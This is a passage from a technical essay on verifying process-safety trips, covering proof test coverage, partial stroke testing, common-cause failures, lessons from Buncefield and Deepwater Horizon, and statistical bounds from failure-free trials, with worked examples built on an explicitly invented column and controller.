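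### Where coverage figures come from

Manufacturers and certifiers usually derive coverage from a failure analysis of each part in a device. exida asks how each part's failure would affect the product, whether diagnostics would catch it and, if not, whether the proof test would. The company calls this process detailed, systematic and accurate, and says that only someone with intimate knowledge of the product can carry it out. exida developed the technique and publishes the resulting figures, so it has a commercial interest in saying so. But the need for product knowledge is a reasonable point, because a plant engineer can rarely open a transmitter and list what every component does when it breaks.

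Mostia is more sceptical about the coverage figure used in the calculation. In Control Global he writes that it is commonly "an educated guess", because there is no recognised way to calculate coverage easily. A manufacturer's figure excludes local conditions, and a plant's procedures and habits can affect coverage more than the device does. Mostia wants owners to analyse the whole safety function, get a list of untested failure modes from the manufacturer, and reduce them until coverage typically exceeds 95%. Based on the table above, a trip could meet that rule of thumb and still miss its target.

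Published ranges for proof test coverage are too wide to settle the matter. Merten (2025), in *Safety*, gives typical coverage of 85% to 95% for a pressure transmitter, 95% to 99% for a logic solver, and 50% to 95% for a valve. If the valve accounted for all the invented trip's failures, 95% coverage would give an average probability of failure on demand of 3.0 × 10⁻³, which is in SIL 2, and 50% coverage would give 1.4 × 10⁻², which is in SIL 1. An owner could therefore claim SIL 2 by picking a favourable figure from the range.

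Engineers also disagree about which failures to count. Hauge and colleagues include systematic failures in their method because they want the calculation to reflect everything that disables a trip in service. Mostia says that adding systematic failures to random ones is like adding apples and oranges. Including systematic failures gives a more accurate total if someone can estimate how often they happen. Nobody could estimate that for the faulty start-up bypass described earlier.

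### Moving the valve part of the way

Fully closing the shutoff valve stops the column, which is expensive, and restarting a plant carries its own risks. A partial stroke test moves the valve only a short distance, perhaps 15% or 20% of its travel, and then reopens it. This shows whether the valve has seized and barely affects the process.

Rausand and Lundteigen estimate the coverage of such a test by listing the ways a valve fails dangerously, weighting each by how common it is, and judging how much of it a partial stroke would reveal. Their example uses weights drawn from OREDA, an industry database of equipment failures, together with expert judgement:

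| Failure | Share of undetected dangerous failures | Fraction a partial stroke can reveal | Contribution to coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not start moving | 32% | 100% | 32% |
| Starts but does not close fully | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Starts late | 16% | 100% | 16% |
| Closes too slowly | 24% | 70% | 17% |
| Minor leak when closed | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Major leak when closed | 8% | 0% | 0% |

The contributions add up to about 65%. Rausand and Lundteigen then reduce the total to account for doubts about the testing equipment, using a ten-question checklist with questions such as whether the equipment measures the stem's actual movement and whether anyone checks the position indicators. Their example scores 0.89, which reduces coverage to about 58%. The scoring is generous, since a "no" in the example still earns half the credit for a question.

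Coverage also depends on the plant. If the invented column could tolerate a small steam leak through the closed valve, a minor leak would not be a dangerous failure. Removing it from the table would raise coverage to about 66%, with no change to the valve or the test.

Suppose the valve accounts for all the invented trip's failures, the yearly full test is perfect, and a monthly partial stroke has 58% coverage. Faults that the partial stroke reveals now go undetected for half a month on average instead of half a year, and the PFDavg falls from 1.75 × 10⁻³ to about 8 × 10⁻⁴. The owner could instead use the partial strokes to extend the full test interval to two years, which would give a PFDavg of about 1.6 × 10⁻³, still slightly better than the original.

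The benefit is much smaller if the full test misses 20% of faults. A partial stroke mostly finds faults that the full test would have found later, so the PFDavg falls only from 6.7 × 10⁻³ to 5.7 × 10⁻³. This is why Mostia calls it bad engineering practice to use partial tests to make up for low coverage.

Partial stroke equipment can also stop the plant. In an example from Rausand and Lundteigen, a timer fails to reset and the valve closes completely. Frequent tests add wear, particularly to the small solenoid valves that control the actuator. If the owner lengthens the interval between full tests, the valve rarely makes its full movement, so failures to close or seal completely may become more common.

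### Two channels and common causes

Installing a second channel, with its own transmitter, logic solver and steam valve, also lowers the PFD, because either channel can then stop the heat. If the channels failed independently, the chance that both had failed at time t would be (λt)², which averages λ²T²/3 over a test interval. For two copies of the invented trip with perfect yearly tests, that average is about 4 × 10⁻⁶.

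No engineer should believe that figure. The same batch of faulty seals could disable both valves, or a technician could set both transmitters to the wrong pressure on the same afternoon. The factor β allows for this. It is the fraction of a channel's failures whose cause also disables the other channel. With perfect tests, the average becomes

PFDavg ≈ ((1 − β)λT)²/3 + βλT/2.

If β is 5%, an invented value, common causes contribute 8.8 × 10⁻⁵ and independent failures 3.7 × 10⁻⁶. The pair is then about 19 times less likely to fail on demand than the single trip. Because nearly all the remaining risk comes from common causes, a third identical channel would help very little.

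Two channels also mean more false shutdowns, since either one can stop the column by mistake. Owners who can't accept that often install three and require two to agree. Before the β correction, the independent part is then λ²T², three times the pair's λ²T²/3. The common-cause part doesn't change if β is the same.

Duplication can also make up for a poor test, but only if β is low for the faults that the test misses. With 80% coverage, a 15-year life and β still at 5%, Rausand and Lundteigen's formula for imperfect tests gives the pair a PFDavg of about 4 × 10⁻⁴, well within the target. That calculation applies the same β to the faults that tests reveal and to those they miss. There is good reason to doubt this, because faults escape a proof test because of the equipment's design or the test procedure, and both channels share these. If β were 40% for the untested faults, their common causes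 alone would contribute 2.1 × 10⁻³ to the PFDavg, and the pair would miss the target. Using a different type of transmitter and valve in the second channel, with a different test, would give the owner a better case for a low β.

### A test unlike the emergency

A proof test on a shut-down column closes a cold valve with no steam behind it, but during a demand the valve must close hot and against pressure. Mostia advises owners who test at ambient conditions to consider how they will compensate for the difference.

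A proof test can miss a fault if it does not reproduce the condition the device must detect. In 2005, operators at BP's Texas City refinery overfilled a process unit during start-up, and the high-level alarm on a drum in its relief system did not sound before the explosion. Instrument technicians had tested the alarm every six months, usually by pushing its float up with a metal rod. This concealed a defect that probably stopped the float from working properly in liquid. *Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2014), a U.S. Chemical Safety Board report on a later disaster, notes that the manufacturer recommended raising the liquid level in the alarm's chamber instead.

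### The switch at Buncefield

A proof test can also leave working equipment disabled. Early on 11 December 2005, petrol overflowed from Tank 912 at the Buncefield oil depot in Hertfordshire, England. The vapour spread into a cloud about 360 metres across and exploded. The blast injured more than 40 people, and the fire burned for five days.

Two systems should have prevented the overflow. A gauge showed operators the level and sounded alarms as the tank filled, but at 3:05 a.m. its reading froze while the petrol kept rising. A separate high-level switch should then have closed the valves on the incoming pipelines, but it didn't, and at 5:37 petrol began to spill from the roof vents. *Buncefield*, the 2011 report by the regulator, the COMAH Competent Authority, traces the switch's failure to a missing padlock.

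In normal use, the tank's floating lid would lift a weight that hung from the switch, raising a magnet that triggered the alarm circuit. A technician could test the switch by raising a lever, which moved the same magnet without any petrol near the top of the tank. The technician then had to return the lever to horizontal. TAV Engineering, which made the switch, had also designed it to detect low levels, and for that use a technician tested it by pushing the lever down. On a high-level switch like the one on Tank 912, the lower position served no purpose and disabled the switch.

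The padlock held the lever horizontal. TAV did not explain its importance to the installer, Motherwell Control Systems, whose staff apparently thought it was there to deter tampering. They fitted the switch without the padlock. After periodic tests, the lever either stayed in the disabled position or was free to fall into it.

The lever test could pass every time even if the switch was inoperative between tests, because raising the lever activated the alarm circuit regardless of what happened afterwards. The test also left out the floating lid and the weight, so it never checked the whole chain.

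The λT/2 formula does not account for tests that leave the equipment disabled. It assumes the PFD is zero just after every test, but after such a test the PFD is one. Suppose technicians on the invented column forget to reconnect the transmitter after one test in 500, and nobody notices until the next test. That mistake alone adds 2 × 10⁻³ to the PFDavg, which is the entire target. Testing more often would not reduce this contribution, because each test is another chance to make the same mistake.

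Mostia recommends that technicians sign off each step, with a second signature where necessary. On the column, after reconnecting the transmitter, the technician could finish by comparing the trip's pressure reading with the controller's. A better design can remove the opportunity for error. After the explosion, TAV added a pin that stopped the lever from moving below horizontal.

Buncefield's managers also tolerated known failures. Staff knew by early April 2004 that the old switch on Tank 912 was not working, but the tank stayed in use until a new switch arrived on 1 July. The old switch's PFD was therefore one for about three months. The courts later convicted five companies, which HSE's *Buncefield response* says had to pay almost £10 million in fines and costs.

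### The blowout preventer on the Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, oil and gas escaped from the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, killing 11 people. The well had a blowout preventer on the seabed, a stack of hydraulic devices for sealing it. One device, the blind shear ram, could cut through the drill pipe and seal the well. An emergency system called the deadman was supposed to close this ram automatically if the rig lost power, communications and hydraulic pressure.

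The deadman had two control pods, blue and yellow, and needed only one of them to work. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that both had wiring faults. In the blue pod, the faults had probably drained a battery before the day of the accident, leaving the pod unable to act. In the yellow pod, a valve that fed the ram had two coils, either of which should have been able to open it. The miswired coils opposed each other and kept the valve shut when both had power. The deadman probably worked that night because a second drained battery cut the power to one coil, which allowed the other to open the valve.

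The well stayed open anyway. The Board concluded that the pipe had buckled and moved off-centre, so the ram cut only part of it and could not seal. Earlier investigations disagreed about when the ram closed, and the Board acknowledged that it could not rule out all of their theories. On the Board's account, the wiring faults did not keep the well open, but they still matter to an assessor because, with the blue pod already dead, the deadman would probably not have closed the ram at all if the drained battery in the yellow pod had still been working.

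Crews tested much of the blowout preventer every week. US rules required weekly tests of the ram's low-pressure closing function, which crews used in ordinary operations. No rule required tests of the deadman or the high-pressure function it would use to close the ram in an emergency, and the routine tests left both out. Those tests also closed the ram with no pipe in the way, because cutting pipe can damage it.

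Testing the whole deadman at once might not have exposed the wiring faults either. The ram closes if either pod works, so the crew would see a pass even if the other pod had failed. The Board warned in 2014 that newly introduced tests could therefore still miss such faults. The manufacturer's factory test avoided this by checking each of the four electronic modules, two in each pod, separately. The manufacturer's test for rebuilt valves powered each coil alone and then both together. The miswired valve would have passed with either coil alone but failed with both. The Board found no record that anyone had run this test on that valve.

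The same mistake could hide a failure in a hypothetical two-channel trip. If technicians always raised the pressure signal to both channels together and checked that the steam stopped, a dead channel could go unnoticed for years because the other would still stop the steam. Over a 15-year life, the contribution from independent failures would rise from about 4 × 10⁻⁶ to 9 × 10⁻⁵. Testing each channel separately prevents this but takes slightly longer.

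### Revising the failure rate

The λ of 4 × 10⁻⁷ per hour used here is invented. A real value might come from a manufacturer's analysis, and the plant can check whether it is realistic against its own test records. Hauge and colleagues say that researchers have proposed procedures for updating failure rates and test intervals during operation. HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry* refers owners to IEC 60300-3-2 and ISO 14224 for collecting the data.

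One trip provides little data. At the assumed rate, it would have about a 5% chance of an undetected dangerous failure in 15 years, so a clean record would be unsurprising even if λ were several times too low. Suppose the column's owner has 40 trips of the same design in similar service. Over five years they accumulate about 1.75 million hours, in which 0.7 failures would be expected at rate λ, but the yearly tests find three.

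Three failures in 1.75 million hours is a rate of 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, but it would be rash to discard the manufacturer's figure on the strength of three events. A common statistical compromise is to treat the original estimate as though it came from an earlier record. If the owner gives it the weight of one failure in 2.5 million hours, the combined rate is

(1 + 3) ÷ (2.5 million + 1.75 million hours) = 9.4 × 10⁻⁷ per hour.

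Even with perfect coverage, the PFDavg is now 4.1 × 10⁻³, twice the target. To meet the target, the owner would have to test about every five months or find out why the trips are failing. This result depends heavily on the weight given to the manufacturer's estimate. If the owner had treated that estimate as ten failures in 25 million hours, the same three failures would have raised the rate only to 4.9 × 10⁻⁷. The owner should choose the weight before seeing the test results.

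The records must also describe the equipment as the technician found it. If someone works a stiff valve loose before the official test and then writes "pass", the failure disappears from the data. A test with 80% coverage also reveals only 80% of failures, so the true λ is probably higher than the one estimated from the records. Real demands and false trips can reveal some of the failures the test misses, because they close a hot valve against live steam. If the owner records the closing time, each of these events also serves as a proof test under real conditions.

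## Calculating a failure bound from failure-free trials

Proof tests can show how often a valve seizes, but they reveal little about mistakes in a trip's program or a controller's training. The conditions that expose such mistakes arise partly by chance, so an assessor can treat a series of trials as a sample of those conditions and calculate how high the failure probability could be before the trial results became implausible.

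### The bound after a clean run

Suppose a system fails on each demand with probability p, and the result of one demand doesn't affect the others. Its chance of completing n demands without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 0.01, the system has a 37% chance of completing 100 demands without a failure, so such a run is weak evidence that p is below 0.01. It has only about a 5% chance of completing 300 without a failure.

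To find an upper confidence bound, the assessor chooses a confidence level, usually 95%, and looks for the p at which a clean run would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 1 − 0.95 = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, if a system handles n independent demands without failing, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure probability per demand is about 3/n. At 99% confidence the 3 becomes 4.6, because ln 0.01 is −4.605. A system with failure probability p fails once every 1/p demands on average, so ruling out that failure rate at 95% confidence takes a failure-free run about three times as long as the average interval between failures.

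The same reasoning works for a system that acts continuously. If it fails at a constant rate λ, its chance of running for a time T without failing is e^(−λT). Setting that to 0.05 gives

λ ≈ 3/T,

in failures per hour if T is in hours, or per year if T is in years.

### What 95% confidence means

The 95% means that if assessors applied the method to many systems, the bound would be at or above the true failure probability at least 95% of the time. The 95% is not the probability that a particular system meets its target, because that also depends on how good the system was likely to be before testing.

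Suppose suppliers offer 1,000 trip programs, of which 100 never fail and 900 have a PFD of 2 × 10⁻³. A program passes if it completes 1,500 trials without failing. All 100 perfect programs pass, and so do about 45 of the others, since each has about a 5% chance of passing. Nearly a third of the programs that pass are therefore imperfect. If 900 programs were perfect and 100 were not, only about five of the roughly 905 that passed would be imperfect.

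Even specialists describe confidence loosely. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, write that a 95% level represents a better than 19-in-20 chance that the software meets the requirement. That is nearly correct if the assessor believed before the trials that every failure probability from zero to one was equally likely. Such a belief would be strange for a safety system, since it implies an expected PFD of one half. An assessor with better prior evidence can combine it with the trial results, but that requires a different calculation.

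A system that meets the target can also fail the test. If a hypothetical trip's true PFD is 10⁻³, half the target, it has only a 22% chance of completing 1,500 trials without a failure. If its PFD is 2 × 10⁻⁴, the chance is 74%. An owner therefore needs either a system much better than the target or a test plan that allows for one or two failures.

### Trials of the invented trip

The column's trip has to achieve a PFD of 2 × 10⁻³. Demonstrating this at 95% confidence takes 1,497 failure-free demands by the exact formula, or 1,500 by the rule of three. At one real demand every ten years, collecting that many would take about 15,000 years.

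The owner can complete the trials much sooner by feeding simulated pressure rises to the logic solver. If each takes a minute, 1,500 take 25 hours. A trip acts only on demand, so testers can skip the years of waiting between real demands.

Engineers can run 1,500 trials in a day to test the program, but not to test the valve. Closing a valve that often in a day is little evidence that it will move after standing still for a year. *Qualitative Considerations on PFDavg and Bernoulli-pfd* similarly distinguishes PFDavg from the software's failure probability per demand, which does not change between proof tests.

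Hardware failures and program errors must together fit within the same target. With yearly proof tests that find every fault, the column's improved trip has a hardware PFDavg of 1.75 × 10⁻³. That leaves 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ for program errors, and showing that the program stays within that limit takes about 12,000 failure-free trials, or 200 hours at one minute each. The 1,500 trials would be enough only if the hardware never failed.

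### Plant-years for the invented controller

The calculations for the column assume 0.1 demands a year. To support that figure from operating experience, the owner needs 3 ÷ 0.1 = 30 plant-years in which the pressure never reaches 6 bar. This is twice the 15-year service life assumed for the trip, and the makers would probably want to retrain the controller long before then.

Counting the controller's decisions instead of years gives the same bound. The controller makes one decision a minute, or 525,600 a year, so a year without an excursion gives a bound of 3 ÷ 525,600 per decision. Multiplying by 525,600 decisions a year gives a bound of three excursions a year.

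Thirty identical columns could supply the 30 plant-years in one year. Daniels and Tudor (2022) object to this kind of pooling in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, arguing that running a million copies of a program for an hour each gives no confidence that any copy will run for two hours. Similarly, a single year of running the columns would not show what happens after a condenser has collected deposits for five years. Pooling is more convincing if the columns differ in age and have been through different weather.

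A short trial gives only a weak bound. ENEOS Materials' first trial lasted 840 hours, or 0.096 years. If no high-pressure excursion occurs in a run of that length, the 95% upper confidence bound on the excursion rate is 3 ÷ 0.096, or about 31 a year, which is about one every 12 days.

The last column of this table gives the chance that a controller ten times worse than the invented target, with one excursion a year, would still have a clean run:

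| Length of clean run | 95% bound on excursions per year | Chance of a clean run at one excursion a year |
|---|---|---|
| 840 hours | 31 | 91% |
| 1 year | 3 | 37% |
| 5 years | 0.6 | 0.7% |
| 30 years | 0.1 | Practically zero |

A controller that just met the target would have a 99% chance of running for 840 hours without failure. A run of that length would hardly help distinguish it from a controller that fails ten times as often. The run is still worth doing because it would probably expose a controller that fails every few days.

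### After a failure or a repair

One failure does not make the trials useless. The assessor now looks for the p at which one failure or none would have had only a 5% chance. The chance of no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ as before. Exactly one failure could happen on any of the n trials, so its chance is np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. The bound comes from

(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05,

which gives p ≈ 4.74/n. This is the Clopper–Pearson bound, and with no failures it reduces to the earlier formula. One failure in 1,500 trials of the invented trip gives a bound of 3.2 × 10⁻³, which misses the target. Meeting it takes about 2,370 trials with one failure, or 3,150 with two. For the controller, one excursion raises the requirement from 30 plant-years to 47.

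Before testing starts, the owner has to decide how many failures to allow. Suppose the owner plans to run 1,500 trials and allow no failures, but after one failure runs another 870 and claims the one-failure bound. A trip with a PFD of exactly 2 × 10⁻³ passes the original test 5% of the time. It also has a 2.6% chance of failing once in the first 1,500 trials and not at all in the next 870. The procedure would pass it 7.6% of the time, so the claim of 95% confidence would be wrong.

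This calculation assumes that the system stays the same. If a programmer corrects a fault, the earlier trials were run on a different program. Daniels and Tudor compare 10,000 hours without a failure to 10,000 hours in which engineers found and fixed ten faults. Neither program has a known defect at the end, but Daniels and Tudor would expect more failures from the repaired one. They cite research on a numerical library in which typically 80% of the components had no defects, which suggests that a component with one known defect is likely to have others.

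After fixing a failure, engineers usually restart the count of trials. *Black Box Testing for Functional Safety* (Kuball, 2024) describes an example from the nuclear operator EDF Energy. Engineers there tested a device that should raise an alarm when strain changes by more than 60 units in seven seconds. In more than 3,000 trials of about a minute each, it missed some changes just beyond that limit. An undocumented feature rounded the configured time down to the nearest five seconds. The engineers changed the configuration to allow for this and ran a new set of trials with no failures. If the new set was as large as the original, it supports a bound of about 10⁻³.

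Restarting the trials may be stricter than necessary if an engineer can prove that the repair made no other response worse. The one-failure bound for the old program would then also hold for the new one. Such a proof is conceivable for a one-line correction to a trip. It is much harder for a learned controller, because retraining can change its responses to conditions unrelated to the original mistake.

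### The table in Annex D

Annex D of IEC 61508-7 applies this arithmetic to software that already has an operating history. Daniels and Tudor reproduce its table from the 2010 edition:

| Level | Demands, 95% confidence | Demands, 99% confidence | Hours, 95% confidence | Hours, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 3 × 10⁵ | 4.6 × 10⁵ | 3 × 10⁹ | 4.6 × 10⁹ |
| SIL 3 | 3 × 10⁴ | 4.6 × 10⁴ | 3 × 10⁸ | 4.6 × 10⁸ |
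| SIL 2 | 3 × 10³ | 4.6 × 10³ | 3 × 10⁷ | 4.6 × 10⁷ |
| SIL 1 | 3 × 10² | 4.6 × 10² | 3 × 10⁶ | 4.6 × 10⁵ (probably a misprint for 4.6 × 10⁶) |

The SIL 1 figure for hours at 99% must be wrong as printed, since higher confidence cannot require less evidence.

The table here uses the strict end of each band, so its 3,000 failure-free demands for SIL 2 show that the PFD is at most 10⁻³. Ladkin and Littlewood's table uses the lenient end, where 300 failure-free demands show only that the PFD is at most 10⁻², five times the limit for the hypothetical trip. Dividing 3 by the actual target is a safer way to find the number of demands needed.

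Ladkin and Littlewood accept the mathematics but say Annex D explains it sparsely and sometimes misleadingly, covering less than a basic statistics course would. Assessors had told Ladkin that many developers just want to "put in the numbers" from their operating records and read off a SIL. He and Littlewood say this generally won't work, because the records don't meet the conditions the mathematics requires.

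The third edition of IEC 61508, all parts of which are still in development, revises the annex. The catalogue entry for the new Part 7, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), lists new wording, explanations and examples in Annex D, which it describes as covering "proven in use". The list of changes does not mention the table or the conditions for using it.

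### Independent trials

*Software, the Urn Model, and Failure* (Ladkin, 2015) explains the conditions with an urn of white and black balls. Each ball stands for an input to the program, and common inputs have more balls than rare ones. A ball is white if the program handles its input correctly and black if it doesn't. A trial consists of drawing a ball at random, recording its colour, putting it back and stirring. The rule of three then bounds the share of black balls. The rule works for any fixed mixture of inputs, although Ladkin reports that a reliability expert had claimed it worked only if all inputs were equally common.

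Putting the ball back represents returning the program to the same starting state. If the program keeps something in memory from one demand to the next, the urn's contents change between draws. This happens with the start-up bypass described earlier, whose timer stays stuck after a second restart within thirty minutes. If the test equipment reboots the logic solver before every simulated pressure rise, all 1,500 trials will pass, and running more would not reveal the fault.

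Memory within a trial does not invalidate the calculation. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a function that stores a series of temperatures to check whether they are rising too fast. If the function resets for each demand, the whole series counts as one input. The testers of the invented trip could therefore include the column's restarts in each trial, instead of only the final pressure rise. Double restarts would then occur about as often in the trials as in real demands.

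The urn model is harder to apply to software that runs for months. In an example from Ladkin and Littlewood, a client wants to claim SIL 3 for a real-time operating system with about 10⁸ failure-free hours. Those hours exceed the requirement in their own table but are only a third of the figure in Annex D. Ladkin and Littlewood object that everything between start-up and shutdown is a single input, and that such a long sequence will probably never occur twice. They cannot see how to show that future sequences will follow the same distribution as past ones. The invented controller poses a similar difficulty because the pressure it reads now depends on the moves it made an hour ago.

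### The same operational profile

Trials must also match the operational profile, the probability distribution of the conditions a system meets in real use. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the match be exact, and they give the example of software with a maintenance mode. A certain combination of inputs switches the software into this mode, where it stops doing its normal job. The supplier's operating record omits the mode because nobody regards maintenance as operation. If a customer's plant occasionally produces that combination, the software will fail there repeatedly, even though every other input is as common as it was in the record.

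The record may also omit an input that nobody recognizes as one. In another of their examples, a developer assured assessors that a program did not depend on satellite positioning (GPS). The program did not need location, and the developer had tried to avoid the dependence. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the program soon stopped working properly. No number of failure-free hours with a good GPS signal would have revealed the dependence.

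Perfect identity is more than any real plant can offer, but some of the damage from a mismatch is calculable. Suppose a fraction w of real demands involves conditions missing from the trials, and the trials match the rest. In the worst case the system fails on all of the missing ones, so the PFD is at most about

3/n + w.

If a partly blocked condenser accounts for one in 200 of the invented column's demands and the testers left it out, w is 0.005. That is two and a half times the trip's target, and running more trials does not reduce it. The formula is useful for omissions that someone knows about, but it would not have helped with the GPS jammer, because nobody could have assigned a value to w.

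Choosing difficult tests also changes the profile. Kuball distinguishes statistical testing from what EDF Energy calls enhanced functional testing, in which engineers concentrate on particular scenarios or weaknesses. She says enhanced functional testing gives qualitative confidence but no figure for the PFD. Hard cases may be more likely than typical ones to reveal a fault, but they are not counted in n.

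### Recognising every failure

The urn model also assumes that someone records each colour correctly. Ladkin imagines a blind recorder who guesses the colours, so the records contain no information about the balls. In practice, one failure can hide another. If the power supply fails during a trial, for instance, testers may blame the hardware and never notice that the program would have responded wrongly anyway.

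If testers notice each failure independently with probability d, they observe failures with probability dp per trial, and the bound becomes 3/(dn). With d at 80%, 1,500 clean trials of the invented trip support a bound of 2.5 × 10⁻³ instead of 2 × 10⁻³. This modest increase assumes that testers miss failures at random. If they always miss a certain kind, such as a valve command that arrives three seconds late, the trials put no limit on how often it happens.

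Thousands of trials need an automatic check on the results, called an oracle. According to Kuball, EDF Energy tested a replacement controller for steam-generator pressure by comparing it with a model controller and the obsolete controller. The comparison exposed a configuration error caused by a lack of information about the controller's internal algorithm. All the tests passed after engineers corrected the error.

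### Is the model wrong for software?

Daniels and Tudor reject the approach for most software. They say it assumes that a program has the same probability of success every time it runs, but stored data and a changing environment usually prevent this. In one of their examples, a program that cannot handle 29 February is started on 1 March 2016. It runs correctly for 35,040 hours, until the end of 28 February 2020, and fails the next day.

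The bound holds in this example. After 35,040 hours without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 8.6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, or about one failure every 16 months. The program's actual rate is lower, at one failure every four years. The bound does not imply that the program is free of faults.

Pooling records across copies makes the leap-day fault much more serious. A thousand copies running throughout 2017 would accumulate 8.76 million hours without a failure, which gives a bound of 3.4 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. The true long-run rate is more than 80 times higher. The records are not independent, because all the copies share a calendar and would fail on the same day.

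Daniels and Tudor accept that the model may suit an interlock with simple logic and no memory, which is close to the invented trip. For other software they prefer formal methods, which use mathematical proof to show that a program meets its specification. Tudor's company sells a tool for this, and part of the evidence he and Daniels present is a trial of that tool. They also acknowledge that software can follow its requirements exactly and still cause an accident because the requirements were wrong.

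For very small programs, testing every input is another option. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, reports running 320 test cases a second on one processor core, with the oracle taking most of the time. At that speed, a trip that reads pressure as a 16-bit number could be tested on all 65,536 possible readings in under four minutes. But this would cover only single readings, whereas the stuck timer occurs only after a sequence of events, and there are far too many sequences to test them all.

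### Failure rates too low to test

Some targets are too strict to verify by testing, even if every condition holds. The standard argument comes from *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), by the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli. It considers systems whose failure rate must be below 10⁻⁷ per hour, such as aircraft flight controls. A system with a 10⁻⁹ probability of failing in a ten-hour flight has a mean time to failure of 10¹⁰ hours. Testing one copy until it fails would take 1.14 million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

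Programmers normally fix bugs as testing reveals them, so Butler and Finelli asked whether the trend of improvement could replace some of the trials. In data from an earlier experiment, one program's failure probability per input fell from 98% to less than 0.1% over six successive versions. By extending a line fitted to this trend, they estimated that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the flight-control target, and that the last bug would take about 340,000 years to appear. Across the experiment's six programs, that time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. These estimates assume, without any way to check, that the trend continues far beyond the data.

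Butler and Finelli acknowledge an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs and can be tested quickly. If a system gets one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 16 days. The invented trip is such a system, although Butler and Finelli consider these systems outside the scope of their paper.

The controller's target of 0.1 demands a year, or 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, is also outside the range they called infeasible, although 30 plant-years of operation is still hard to obtain. Their argument applies fully if the owner removes the trip and relies on the controller alone. The target then becomes 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, and a 95% bound at that level would require 15,000 plant-years without an accident.

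### Why redundant versions don't help

A common proposal is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the output that the majority of versions agree on. Suppose each version fails on one execution in a million. If their failures are independent, the probability that at least two fail on the same execution is about 3 × 10⁻¹². At one execution a second, that is roughly 10⁻⁸ per hour. Testers could confirm the one-in-a-million rate for each version and calculate the joint failure rate from it.

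The calculation holds only if the versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli note that without independence, the probability of a system failure in an hour could be anything from zero to about 1%. Two versions that fail on the same input outvote the third, so the system fails at least as often as any two versions fail together. To show that joint failures are rare enough, testers would have to observe the versions together for as long as it would take to test a single program of the same reliability.

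A feasible test can badly mislead testers about whether two versions fail independently. Suppose each version fails once in 10⁵ hours and both fail together once in 10⁷ hours. If their failures were independent, they would fail together at a rate on the order of 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, a thousand times less often. A century of testing would still have a 92% chance of showing no joint failure, and the testers might well conclude that the versions were independent.

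Experimental evidence suggests that different versions of a program do not fail independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson gave a million inputs to 27 versions of the same program. The versions failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, but several failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Butler and Finelli say other researchers confirmed the result. Programmers find the same parts of a problem difficult, and a mistake in the specification affects every version. Two learned controllers could also share a mistake if their makers trained both in a simulator that did not include a blocked condenser.

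Separate versions can still reduce failures. Daniels and Tudor cite Les Hatton's 1997 analysis of the Knight and Leveson data, in which he found that a majority vote among three versions was five to nine times more reliable than a single version. If the versions had failed independently at the average rate, the vote would have been nearly 500 times more reliable. A five-fold gain may be worth paying for, but it does not bring a program that testers can check to a target failure rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour.

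### Sizewell B

Nuclear engineers have used statistical testing on real shutdown systems, where the targets are often loose enough to make it practical. Sizewell B, a power station in England, has a computer-based primary protection system that shuts down the reactor. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* gives the system's required PFD as 10⁻³. Showing this takes about 3,000 failure-free demands at 95% confidence, or 4,600 at 99%. According to UK Parliament's *Sizewell B*, the nuclear inspectorate would not consent to the system's use without an acceptable safety case, and wanted comprehensive testing from prototype to production.

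Tooley and Stokes (1992), in *Dynamic testing of the primary protection system [at Sizewell B]*, described tests planned for the second half of that year. Engineers would connect a representative set of the equipment to a test harness developed by Rolls-Royce and Associates. The full system has four divisions and acts when two agree, but the statistical tests used only one. This leaves the voting untested, but it loses little else if all four divisions run the same program, because voting gives no protection against a mistake they share.

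The inputs came from a model of the plant, since nobody could put a real reactor through thousands of accidents. May, Hughes and Lunn (1995), in *Reliability estimation from appropriate testing of plant protection software*, warn that such a model must produce events that could really happen, and in realistic proportions. This is the same requirement for a matching operational profile. Ashmore cites their work as the source of numerical reliability estimates for the Sizewell B software, but adds that the technique never became widely used.

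### The test-reactor loop in Idaho

A later study, *Development of A Statistical Testing Approach for Quantifying Safety-Related Digital System* (Chu, Varuttamaseni and colleagues, 2017), reported its method and results in unusual detail. The study, done for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), examined a controller at the Advanced Test Reactor in Idaho. The controller runs a cooling loop for experiments inside the reactor and shuts the reactor down if the loop's flow, pressure or temperature passes a limit, so a single computer handles both control and protection.

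Chu and colleagues began with an existing risk assessment of the reactor. It listed combinations of component failures that could cause an unwanted rise in reactor power, with an estimated frequency for each. They drew 10,000 samples from the 200 most frequent combinations, choosing the more common ones more often. For each sample they chose details at random, such as the size of a leak or how fast a valve closed. A simulation of the loop turned these into readings over time, and a test computer fed the readings to a copy of the controller as electrical signals.

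In the first run, the controller tripped too late in 27 cases, too early in 964, and appeared not to trip at all in one. The team could not reproduce the failure to trip and attributed it to the test equipment. They then removed artificial noise from the signals, calibrated the equipment more carefully, measured how long the controller took to respond, and revised the time window for a correct trip. When they repeated the 10,000 cases, 9,939 trips fell inside the window, 45 were late and 16 were early.

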